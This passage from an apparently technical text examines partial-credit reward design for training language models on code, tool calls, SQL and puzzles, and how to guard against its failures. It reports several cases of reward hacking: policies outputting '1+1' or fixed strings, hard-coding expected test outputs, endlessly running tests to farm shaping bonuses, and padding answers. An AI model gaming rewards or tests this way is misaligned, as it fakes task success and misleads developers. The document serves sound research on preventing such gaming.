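- the share of tests passed
- the similarity between the program's syntax tree and that of a reference solution.

The first three are stages, and the fourth is similarity to a reference. An ordinary parser would reject a program over one mistake, so the syntax score uses an error-tolerant parser. The score is still fairly strict. In a function with ten statements of equal length, one broken statement lowers the score to about 0.45, because it also invalidates the surrounding function.

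The tree similarity is $1 - \text{TED}/(|A|+|B|)$, where TED is the standard tree edit distance and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the sizes of the two trees. Before comparing them, the program renames variables consistently, so using different names doesn't lower the similarity. When a problem has several reference solutions, the program uses the nearest one.

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 over six programming benchmarks and the share of training groups whose rewards were all nearly equal.

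| Reward | Pass@1 | Groups with almost no spread |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8% | – |
| Binary, all tests or nothing | 47.9% | 66% |
| Share of tests passed | 48.4% | 43% |
| Score from a separate neural network | 48.5% | 14% |
| All four parts, added throughout | 49.1% | 28% |
| All four parts, with changing emphasis | 50.3% | 20% |

Replacing the binary reward with the share of tests passed improved results by half a point. Using the neural network's score instead left far fewer groups with identical rewards but improved results by almost nothing more. Differences in reward within a group help only if they steer training towards correct programs, and this result suggests that in many of the extra groups with differing rewards, they did not.

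The full method shifts emphasis during training from syntax to execution, and then to tests and structure, moving on when validation scores stop rising. It also adjusts each token's contribution to the update according to its probability under the policy. These additions account for much of the gain. The score drops to 49.1% without the changing emphasis and to 49.4% without the token weighting. But they aren't enough by themselves. A version that kept both but rewarded only the share of tests passed scored 48.4%, the same as ordinary training with that reward.

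Removing tree similarity from the reward lowered the score by 0.6 points, to 49.7%. This comparison comes closest to testing edit distance in ordinary programming, and it shows a small positive effect. Adding similarity to the test score also breaks the rule that failures should score below valid outputs. In the final stage, a program that passes nine of ten tests with a similarity of 0.9 gets 1.8 points from tests and similarity, while one that passes all ten with a similarity of 0.7 gets 1.7. The reward's other two terms don't change this order, because both programs run.

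Wang and colleagues also classified the trained models' outputs. Compared with binary training, the full method reduced syntax errors, crashes and timeouts from a combined 20.1% of outputs to 13.6%. The share of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose by 4.1 points, while the share of correct programs rose by only 2.4.

### Two opposite findings on tool calls

A tool call usually has one correct form, so similarity to a reference approximates distance from validity better for tool calls than for programs. Even so, two studies from spring 2025 reached opposite conclusions about partial credit.

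*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and 4,000 examples to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its reward gives points for matching the reference call's tool name, parameter names and parameter values. It rescales the total to between −3 and 3, then adds 1 if the whole response has the right format. The paper also tested an all-or-nothing version on three of the smaller models, in which only an exact match earns points for the call. The scores below are from the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool use.

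| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing call | Graded call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 19.4% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 22.1% | 36.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33.0% | 51.4% | 53.0% |

Two intermediate versions mostly scored in between. Qian and colleagues conclude that finer rewards give a richer learning signal, but the detailed scores suggest that the gains had more than one source. The smallest Qwen model wrote synthetic test calls about equally well under both rewards (78.0% against 76.4%), but its ability to recognise when no available tool fitted the request differed widely (56.4% against 12.2%). For the Llama model, grading raised accuracy on synthetic calls from 52.0% to 74.4% and hardly affected its ability to recognise unsuitable tools.

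They also narrowed the call reward to between −1 and 1 without changing the format point, which lowered the smallest model's score by 6.7 percentage points and the other two models' scores by between 1 and 2. The overall scale of a reward doesn't affect GRPO, but this change raised the format's share of the total range from a seventh to a third. Shifting the emphasis gradually from format to correctness during training gave the two larger models their best scores, 53.8% and 46.9%. With an abrupt shift after 30 steps, all three models scored lower than with the original reward.

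A month later, *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a strict binary reward was better. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data drawn from about 70,000 cleaned examples. The reward was 1 if the response had the right format and the call matched the reference exactly, ignoring argument order, and 0 otherwise. This model averaged 84.8% on BFCL's single-turn categories. Giving 0.2 for the right format lowered the average to 83.7%, and giving another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.6%. With both partial rewards, most of the loss was on requests from real users, where accuracy fell from 80.4% to 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to earn the partial rewards without completing the call.

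These results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments compared different rewards. The all-or-nothing version in the first study still gives a separate point for format, so a well-formatted wrong call scores a seventh of the way up the scale. That is close to the 0.2 for format that did worse than strict binary in the second study. Only the second study tested a strict binary reward, and it did not test credit for arguments. Both findings could be right if credit for format alone is worse than both detailed credit and no partial credit.

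### Both tool-call rewards on the same data

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,000 examples with a binary reward, with the graded reward from the first study, and with a gated reward of their own. The gated reward gives 0.4 for the right tool name, another 0.3 if the parameter names are also right, and a further 0.3 if the values are right too.

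Suppose the right call is "get_weather" with "city" set to Paris. The last two columns of the table leave out the separate points for format.

| Model's call | Strict binary | Credit for format and name | Graded | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather, city = Paris | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| get_weather, city = Rome | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| get_weather, town = Paris | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 |
| book_hotel, city = Paris | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

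The graded reward gives the same score to a call that books a hotel in Paris as to one that checks the weather in Rome. The gate prevents this by giving no credit for arguments when the tool is wrong. Edit distance between the call texts would have a similar problem, since a short tool name contributes little to the distance when the arguments are long.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on BFCL and on API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark. They trained on all the examples in every pass, and separately with a method that selects prompts close to the policy's current ability plus some harder ones.

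| Reward | API-Bank, all prompts | BFCL, all prompts | API-Bank, selected prompts | BFCL, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.5% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 57.4% |
| Graded | 64.3% | 57.7% | 65.3% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 59.6% | 72.2% | 62.9% |

In all four columns, detailed credit beat the binary reward and the gate improved on detailed credit. Before training, the model scored 62.5% on API-Bank and 42.0% on BFCL, so binary training on all prompts lowered the API-Bank score. API-Bank has about 600 questions, so the 3.9-point gap between binary and graded rewards is about 23 questions. The rewards rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

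Selecting prompts helped the binary reward about as much as partial credit did. Training with the binary reward on selected prompts gave scores of 64.8% and 57.4%, almost the same as training with the graded reward on all prompts. A developer whose binary reward gives too little signal can therefore select prompts instead of changing the reward, although doing both gave the best results here.

This experiment settles the question for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 examples, but it doesn't overturn the result from the larger dataset. On the average of BFCL's synthetic and real-user categories, the binary model trained on 4,000 examples scores 75.4% and the best gated model scores 83.0%. Zhang and colleagues' strict binary model, which had up to 17 times as many training examples, scored 84.8%. The evaluations may differ in detail, but a larger and more varied dataset seems to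 have made up for the coarser reward.

### Database queries

A model that answers questions about a database has to write a query in SQL, the standard database query language. A program can run the query and compare its result with that of a reference query. This method accepts any correct query, even if its text differs from the reference. According to *Progress-SQL* (2026), however, a reward based on matching results is very sparse.

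Reasoning-SQL, a 2025 method, adds partial credit. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes the method's reward as a weighted sum of terms for a correct result, the right tables and columns, valid syntax, a language model's judgement and n-gram overlap (short sequences of words shared with the reference query). Like other comparisons with a single reference, the overlap term can score a wrong query highly. For example, writing MIN instead of MAX leaves most of the text intact but gives the wrong answer.

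One reward in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to edit distance. A language model counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the query from the reference, and the reward is $1/(x+1)$ for $x$ edits, so one edit earns 0.5 and four earn 0.2. A program could calculate the distance exactly and with less compute, though a language model may be better at ignoring trivial differences.

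Partial credit can also depend on the query's result instead of its text. In Think2SQL, another 2025 study, one version of the reward measures precision (the share of the returned data that is correct), recall (the share of the correct result that is returned) and whether the result has the right size. A query that returns eight of the ten correct rows and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of 0.8. An equivalent query gets the full reward however it is worded. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, concludes from the study that such graded signals matter for hard queries.

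Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue for a simple reward. A query earns 1 if its result is correct, 0.1 if it runs but gives a wrong result, and 0 otherwise, so the reward is not quite binary. They tried finer-grained rewards and found no significant improvement. Some also made the policy "lazy", meaning that it settled for easy short-term credit. They report this as a lesson from tuning, not as a controlled comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the tool-call experiments.

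Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on the test set of the standard benchmark BIRD, ranking first among single models at the time. This shows that a nearly binary reward is enough for strong results, but not that the reward caused them. On BIRD's development set, switching to a starting model already specialised in SQL raised the score from 66.6% to 67.9%, and a better prompt raised it to 70.5%. Together, these two changes added 3.9 percentage points, which is more than most of the reward effects in code and tool use.

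Yao and colleagues also removed many of the training questions on which a binary reward would have failed. They kept a synthetic question only if an earlier trained model had solved it at least once in ten attempts. This filtering raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.6% to 66.5%. They then sampled 16 queries per question, which makes it even less likely that every query for a question fails.

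The filtering also made the binary reward more accurate. Many reference queries in the original training data returned nothing, so any wrong query that also returned nothing would have earned full reward. Partial credit wouldn't have fixed this, because the checker would still have accepted those wrong queries as correct.

### When grading helped

The table orders the direct comparisons by how well each model did before training. For programs, the graded reward is the share of tests passed, because the full method changes more than the reward. In the last row, the graded reward gives credit for format and tool name.

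| Model and study | Before training | All-or-nothing | Graded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Qian and colleagues | 19.4% | 36.7% | 46.2% | +9.5 |
| Llama 3B, Qian and colleagues | 22.1% | 36.0% | 44.1% | +8.1 |
| Qwen 3B, Qian and colleagues | 33.0% | 51.4% | 53.0% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 7B, Liu and colleagues | 42.0% | 53.9% | 57.7% | +3.8 |
| Qwen 8B, Wang and colleagues | 44.8% | 47.9% | 48.4% | +0.5 |
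| Qwen 7B, Zhang and colleagues | 67.5% | 84.8% | 82.6% | −2.2 |

Grading helped most where the model started weak, as expected from the argument about all-fail groups. At a success rate of 67.5%, only about 1% of groups of four contain no success, so partial credit adds little and can still distract. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ and benchmark accuracy is only a proxy for the success rate on the training prompts. However, the two middle Qwen models trained on the same 4,000 examples, and the one that started lower gained less.

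Graded rewards don't always help a model that starts out weak. Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, trained models to add five single-digit numbers step by step, with a reward that fell smoothly as the numerical error grew. They had limited success, even on this simple task. Their formula gives 0.95 to an answer that is off by one, which leaves little incentive to get it exactly right. They also used an older training method, so the reward may not be the main reason for the weak results.

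The comparison also depends on which outputs the binary reward accepts. Text similarity had its clearest success in code repair, where the binary reward accepted only one of many correct patches. If a checker can run the output, similarity to a reference is useful only for ranking failures. Adding it to the scores of correct programs, as Wang and colleagues did, can penalise a solution for being unusual. This is less of a problem for tool calls, because a correct call usually looks like the reference.

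The length of training can also change the result. In the programming experiment, rewarding the share of tests passed took 79% as many iterations as the binary reward to reach the binary reward's final validation score, and the full method took 49%. An early comparison would therefore have made graded rewards look better than they did at the end. More training doesn't help if the policy never earns the binary reward, as the exact-match version of code repair shows. But if successes are merely rare, a short run can end before binary training takes off, or before a later stall at near misses. Qian and colleagues trained for fewer than 120 updates (15 passes over 4,000 examples in batches of 512), while binary training in Sun and colleagues' puzzle game took off only after about 450 steps.

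## How partial credit is gamed or misleads, and what limits it

A policy can collect partial credit without attempting the task, which is usually called gaming or reward hacking. It can also attempt the task but earn credit that steers training in an unhelpful direction. Limiting partial credit to answers that meet a condition junk answers fail will stop gaming, but real attempts that earn misplaced credit will usually meet that condition too. A third problem is that the policy can stall at near misses, even with a perfect measure of closeness.

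### Credit for "1+1"

In the Countdown project's early runs with the tree-based reward, before the reward had a gate, the policy learned to earn credit for closeness by writing trivial expressions such as "1+1", whatever numbers the puzzle gave.

On the puzzle that asks for 22 from 3, 5 and 7, "1+1" is four edits from the solution "3\*5+7". The plus sign at the root matches, expanding one 1 into "3\*5" takes three edits, and changing the other 1 to 7 takes one. With $\tau = 2$, "1+1" earns a reward of 0.17 without any arithmetic, and it is too short to get malformed. If a policy's attempts to solve the puzzle either succeed or end in malformed text, it has to solve more than 17% of puzzles for those attempts to earn a higher average reward than "1+1".

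With the gate that requires the given numbers, "1+1" still gets the flat 0.1 for parsing, so the gate removes only part of the reward for answers that don't attempt the puzzle. The policy could also add the given numbers without regard to the target. Here that template produces "3+5+7", which scores 0.40 because only one operator is wrong. The template would score less on many other puzzles, and the student did not report that the policy learned it.

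Scoring a few fixed answers like these on many prompts before training would show how much reward a policy can get without using the prompt. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that turns images of pages into text, describes a similar precaution in which the developers ran every part of their reward on constructed answers before training.

The 0.2 credit in *Agnostics* for programs that ran but gave a wrong answer led to the same kind of gaming. The trained models often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Two models trained with this credit solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained with the binary reward. On a second benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the binary-reward model. That gap could be noise, because two further runs with the binary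 reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The researchers also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and the policy learned to hard-code the expected outputs.

### The agent that kept running tests

Another Stanford student project had a more dramatic collapse. The students trained a network of about 7,000 parameters to direct a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it repaired Python programs. At each of up to 20 steps, the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. The basic reward was 1 for stopping with all the visible tests passing. A "cost-aware" version subtracted a small penalty for computation, and a "shaped" version added eight bonuses and penalties meant to encourage careful checking.

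With the shaped reward, all five random seeds ended at zero on 29 held-out problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python tasks.

| | Cost-aware reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that run the tests | 8% | 31% |
| Share of actions that stop the episode | 19% | 4% |
| Mean episode length | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Held-out problems solved | 78% | 0% |

The size of the bonuses helps explain this. A new test earned 0.05 if it was valid and another 0.10 if it caught an existing bug, so leaving the bug in place kept the second bonus available. Even after the 0.02 penalties for repeating an action and for writing redundant tests, ten such tests would earn more than solving the problem. The controller could have collected these bonuses and then fixed the program, but it rarely chose to stop.

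Four of the five seeds solved 80–90% of a smaller evaluation sample after nine updates, so they had learned the task before their performance collapsed. The collapse happened even though the students had already closed one loophole by giving the bonus for running tests only on the first run after each edit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

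The exact zeros probably exaggerate how far behaviour had changed. The controller's choices still had 88% of the maximum entropy, and a controller that acted at random solved 48% of the problems. The final evaluation was deterministic, so a controller whose most probable action was running the tests could have repeated that action until time ran out.

This reward was given for an agent's actions and did not involve edit distance. A chess policy gets one score for one move, so it can't earn more by writing "Nf4" ten times. But the result would apply directly to an agent that received edit-distance credit for each tool call, because several near misses could then earn more in total than one correct call. Keeping each bonus small does not help if the policy can collect it repeatedly, so the total has to be limited.

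### Padding, repetition and copying

Similarity scores are easy to game when they count how much of the reference appears in an answer and ignore the rest of the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. The first version of this reward measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model wrote far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. Switching to an F1 score, which also accounts for the share of the model's points that match the human's, worked for longer. But late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and the reward for correct final judgements fell.

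*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes similar padding in a model that names the emotions a person is showing. The metric ignored synonyms, so listing more emotion words improved the chance of a match without lowering the score. The researchers added length penalties of three strengths. When the reference has length three and the answer has length six, the penalties leave 25%, 50% or 61% of the reward.

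Edit distance is much less vulnerable to padding because every extra character adds a deletion to the distance. An answer that listed all 20 legal first moves would have perfect recall for any of them, but its normalised distance to the nearest would be about 0.95. Some developers still penalise repetition. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), another model that reads documents, uses edit similarity for some of its tasks and lowers the reward for structural faults, such as ten identical lines in a row. Each kind of fault reduces the reward by 10%, up to a maximum of 40%.

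A likely way to game a reward based on edit distance is to copy the input. Suppose the task is to correct a five-character error in a 2,000-character file. If a policy returns the file unchanged, its normalised distance from the right answer is 0.0025, so it receives 0.9975 under a reward of one minus the distance. Wei and colleagues avoided this in their code-repair experiment by comparing only the changes, not the whole files.

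### Honest attempts that earn the wrong credit

Even if the policy tries to solve every problem, edit distance can mislead it, because similarly spelled outputs can differ in meaning. Evidence from code repair suggests that the score is least reliable for outputs far from the reference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward for textual similarity to the developers' patch, and tested setting the reward to zero when similarity was below 0.5.

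| Reward | Issues fixed, given the right files | Issues fixed, given retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Textual similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Textual similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Similarity judged by a language model | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| The same, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The researchers conclude that low textual similarity is an unreliable guide, whereas a language model's judgement remains informative at low scores. The pattern fits that reading, but the cutoff produced just one or two more fixes on a benchmark of 500 issues. A safer conclusion is that credit for distant outputs had no measurable benefit, so a developer loses little by dropping it.

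The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* points out that an edit distance computed over a whole page can't identify which cell of a table is wrong. On a 3,000-character page, a wrong digit in a company's annual profit adds as much to the distance as a misplaced comma.

### Why the mean reward is not enough

As with the chess reward, the mean reward can rise while valid outputs become no more common, or even rarer. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers to Countdown puzzles are correct and the rest earn 0.15 on average, for a mean of 0.405. If the correct share falls to 25% while the average for the other answers rises to 0.40, the mean rises to 0.55, even though the policy now solves fewer puzzles.

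In a run that followed this pattern, *What Broke & Why* trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of a correctness score, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,300. Doubling the maximum output length did not prevent another collapse, so the author blamed the structure of the reward.

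No one could have seen this decline from the mean reward alone. A trainer needs to record the parts of the reward separately, preferably on held-out prompts as well as the training batch.

| What to log at regular intervals | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Shares of malformed, invalid and valid outputs | Reward rising without more valid outputs |
| Mean credit among invalid outputs only | Near misses getting no nearer |
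| Share of outputs with high credit but a wrong answer | A measure that favours the wrong failures |
| How often the same answer appears for different prompts | Fixed answers such as "1+1" |
| Output length and repetition | Padding |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | Loss of the training signal |

*VeriGate* (2026) combines a check of the final answer with a neural network that scores each reasoning step. It tracks both scores through training, along with the share of wrong answers that get high step scores. *Typhoon OCR 2* reports the share of outputs with zero reward alongside the mean reward. For questions about documents, its mean rose from 0.713 in the first 100 training steps to 0.869 in steps 401–500, and 18.8% of outputs received zero reward. That percentage can't describe the later steps, because it would limit the mean to 0.812. A single percentage for a whole run doesn't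 show whether complete failures became rarer.

### What gates and caps can prevent

*DocPO* (2026) trains a model to transcribe documents and gives no credit for a formula that fails to compile, however much of its text matches the reference. This is the same kind of gate as the requirement to use the given numbers in Countdown. Such a gate works if the policy already passes it reasonably often. Otherwise most outputs score zero, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

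The search agent's bonuses were for good habits, so the agent could earn them all with a wrong answer. To prevent this, *What Broke & Why* multiplies the combined bonuses and penalties by $f\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the correctness score from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. The author argues that a smooth gate is better than an on-off switch because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that can't be the reason, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. A smooth gate can still help by distinguishing between partly correct answers. In the comparison run without the gate, the agent did worse but did not collapse, so the gate may have improved the result rather than prevented a collapse.

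The book warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, a correctness gate again leaves the model with too little signal to learn from. *CADENCE* (2026) had this problem with an early version of its mathematics reward, which gave credit only for correct answers. The researchers added partial credit for wrong answers whose value was close to the right one. Over the first 100 steps, about 49% of answers were correct, and about 12% of the rest earned noticeable partial credit. This raised the share of answers with a reward from 49% to 55%, a modest gain on a task the model could already do about half the time.

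So only correct answers should get credit for good habits, and only wrong answers should get credit for closeness. The Countdown reward follows the second rule, which protects correct but unusual solutions. The rule doesn't change the reward for wrong answers, so it would not have prevented the "1+1" answer.

Capping partial credit below the reward for a valid output wouldn't have stopped it either, because a policy that rarely finds valid answers may still earn more from junk than from attempting valid ones. A gate has to handle that case.

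### Fading the credit out

If partial credit helps a policy start learning but interferes later, a trainer could shrink it gradually. In Countdown, wrong answers that pass the gate would earn $0.1 + \lambda e^{-d/\tau}$, with $\lambda$ falling from 0.5 to 0 over the run.

With GRPO, fading $\lambda$ does not gradually weaken the credit in a group where all eight answers are wrong but pass the gate. Halving $\lambda$ rescales the rewards but leaves every advantage unchanged, so the credit has nearly its full effect at $\lambda = 0.005$ and vanishes only when $\lambda$ reaches zero. Fading does weaken the credit in groups that also contain a correct answer. With RLOO, it weakens the credit in both kinds of group.

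There is little direct evidence on fading out partial credit gradually. Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on puzzles, but they switched abruptly from credit for each test passed to a binary reward. This worked on one family of puzzles and failed on a harder one, which suggests that the timing should depend on whether the policy has begun to produce valid outputs rather than on a fixed number of steps.

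*VeriGate* makes that decision separately for each group, using the step scores only when the final-answer check gives no signal and ordinary GRPO otherwise. Applied to edit distance, this would reward "Nf4" in a group of eight illegal moves but penalise it in a group that included a legal move. The credit would apply less often as all-fail groups became rarer. In *VeriGate*'s experiments, the step scores and final-answer accuracy stayed aligned during training, whereas a policy trained on step scores alone learned to write neatly organised solutions with basic errors. Those scores came from a neural network, so the result is encouraging for edit distance but doesn't test it. Hard prompts would also keep producing all-fail groups, in which junk answers could still earn credit unless a gate excluded them.

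### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

One kind of shaping comes with a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the bonus

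$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. It also has a converse. For any bonus that does not have this form, one can construct a task in which the bonus makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and $\gamma$ is normally 1. The potential after the output ends must then be zero. If the states are $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and then the end, the bonuses add up to

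$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) + \big(0-\Phi(s_T)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every output. For example, $\Phi$ could count how many opening characters match the beginning of some legal first move.

| Bonus for | Nf3 | Nf4 | Qh5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second character | +1 | +1 | 0 |
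| Third character | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending the move | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under potential-based shaping, the near miss "Nf4" gains credit along the way and loses it at the end. If the trainer adds up the rewards and gives GRPO one number per output, the shaping cancels out, and a group of eight illegal moves provides no more signal than before. Crediting each token with the rewards that follow it doesn't help much, because the later bonuses always add up to minus the potential before the token, whichever token the policy writes. On average, they don't change the update. Potential-based shaping is more useful for methods that judge a token partly by its immediate reward.

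In practice, trainers don't subtract partial credit later, so "Nf4" keeps its 2 points and "Qh5" keeps 0, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Treating the whole output as a single action from the prompt to the end does not restore the guarantee. The only bonus the theorem then allows is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every output to a given prompt, while a score based on edit distance varies between outputs.

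If every failure earns less than every valid output, always writing a valid output is still the best policy. But real policies are imperfect, and partial credit can reverse the ranking of two imperfect ones. Suppose valid outputs earn 1, near misses earn 0.40, and other failures earn 0. A policy that is valid 30% of the time and otherwise produces only zero-reward failures averages 0.30, while one that is valid 20% of the time and otherwise writes near misses averages 0.52. Potential-based shaping would add the same constant to both averages, so the first policy would still rank higher.

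### Applying it to scores for reasoning steps

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods derived from this theorem to process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. In the paper's data, each sound line gets +1, each poor line gets −1, and a correct final answer adds 1. A wrong answer with ten sound lines therefore totals 10, more than the 4 for a correct answer with three sound lines.

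One version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts an answer's average step score from each of its steps. The adjusted step scores add up to zero, so the total is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. If edit distance gives an output only one score, this method would always reduce it to zero, because that score is also the average.

Their other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes scores only where necessary. It lowers a wrong answer's total if that total would otherwise reach the best a correct answer can get, and it raises the total of any correct answer that falls short of that best.

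Forbes and colleagues tested both on about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions, checking which answers had the highest total for their question.

| Step scores | Wrong answers with the top total | Correct answers below the top total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta (an earlier correction) | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all answers. With the original scores, only 10.6% of answers had a top total, so about three in ten of those were wrong. The 44.8% is less alarming than it looks, because a correct answer can lose the top place to another correct answer with more sound lines. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS match the proofs. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected scores, so the test shows which answers the rewards would favour but not whether a policy would learn faster or better from them.

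ADOPS is the more relevant of the two for edit distance because it keeps the differences between wrong answers, so a group in which every output fails still provides a signal. If each output has a single score and valid outputs get no shaping, its formula simply caps partial credit just below the reward for a valid output.
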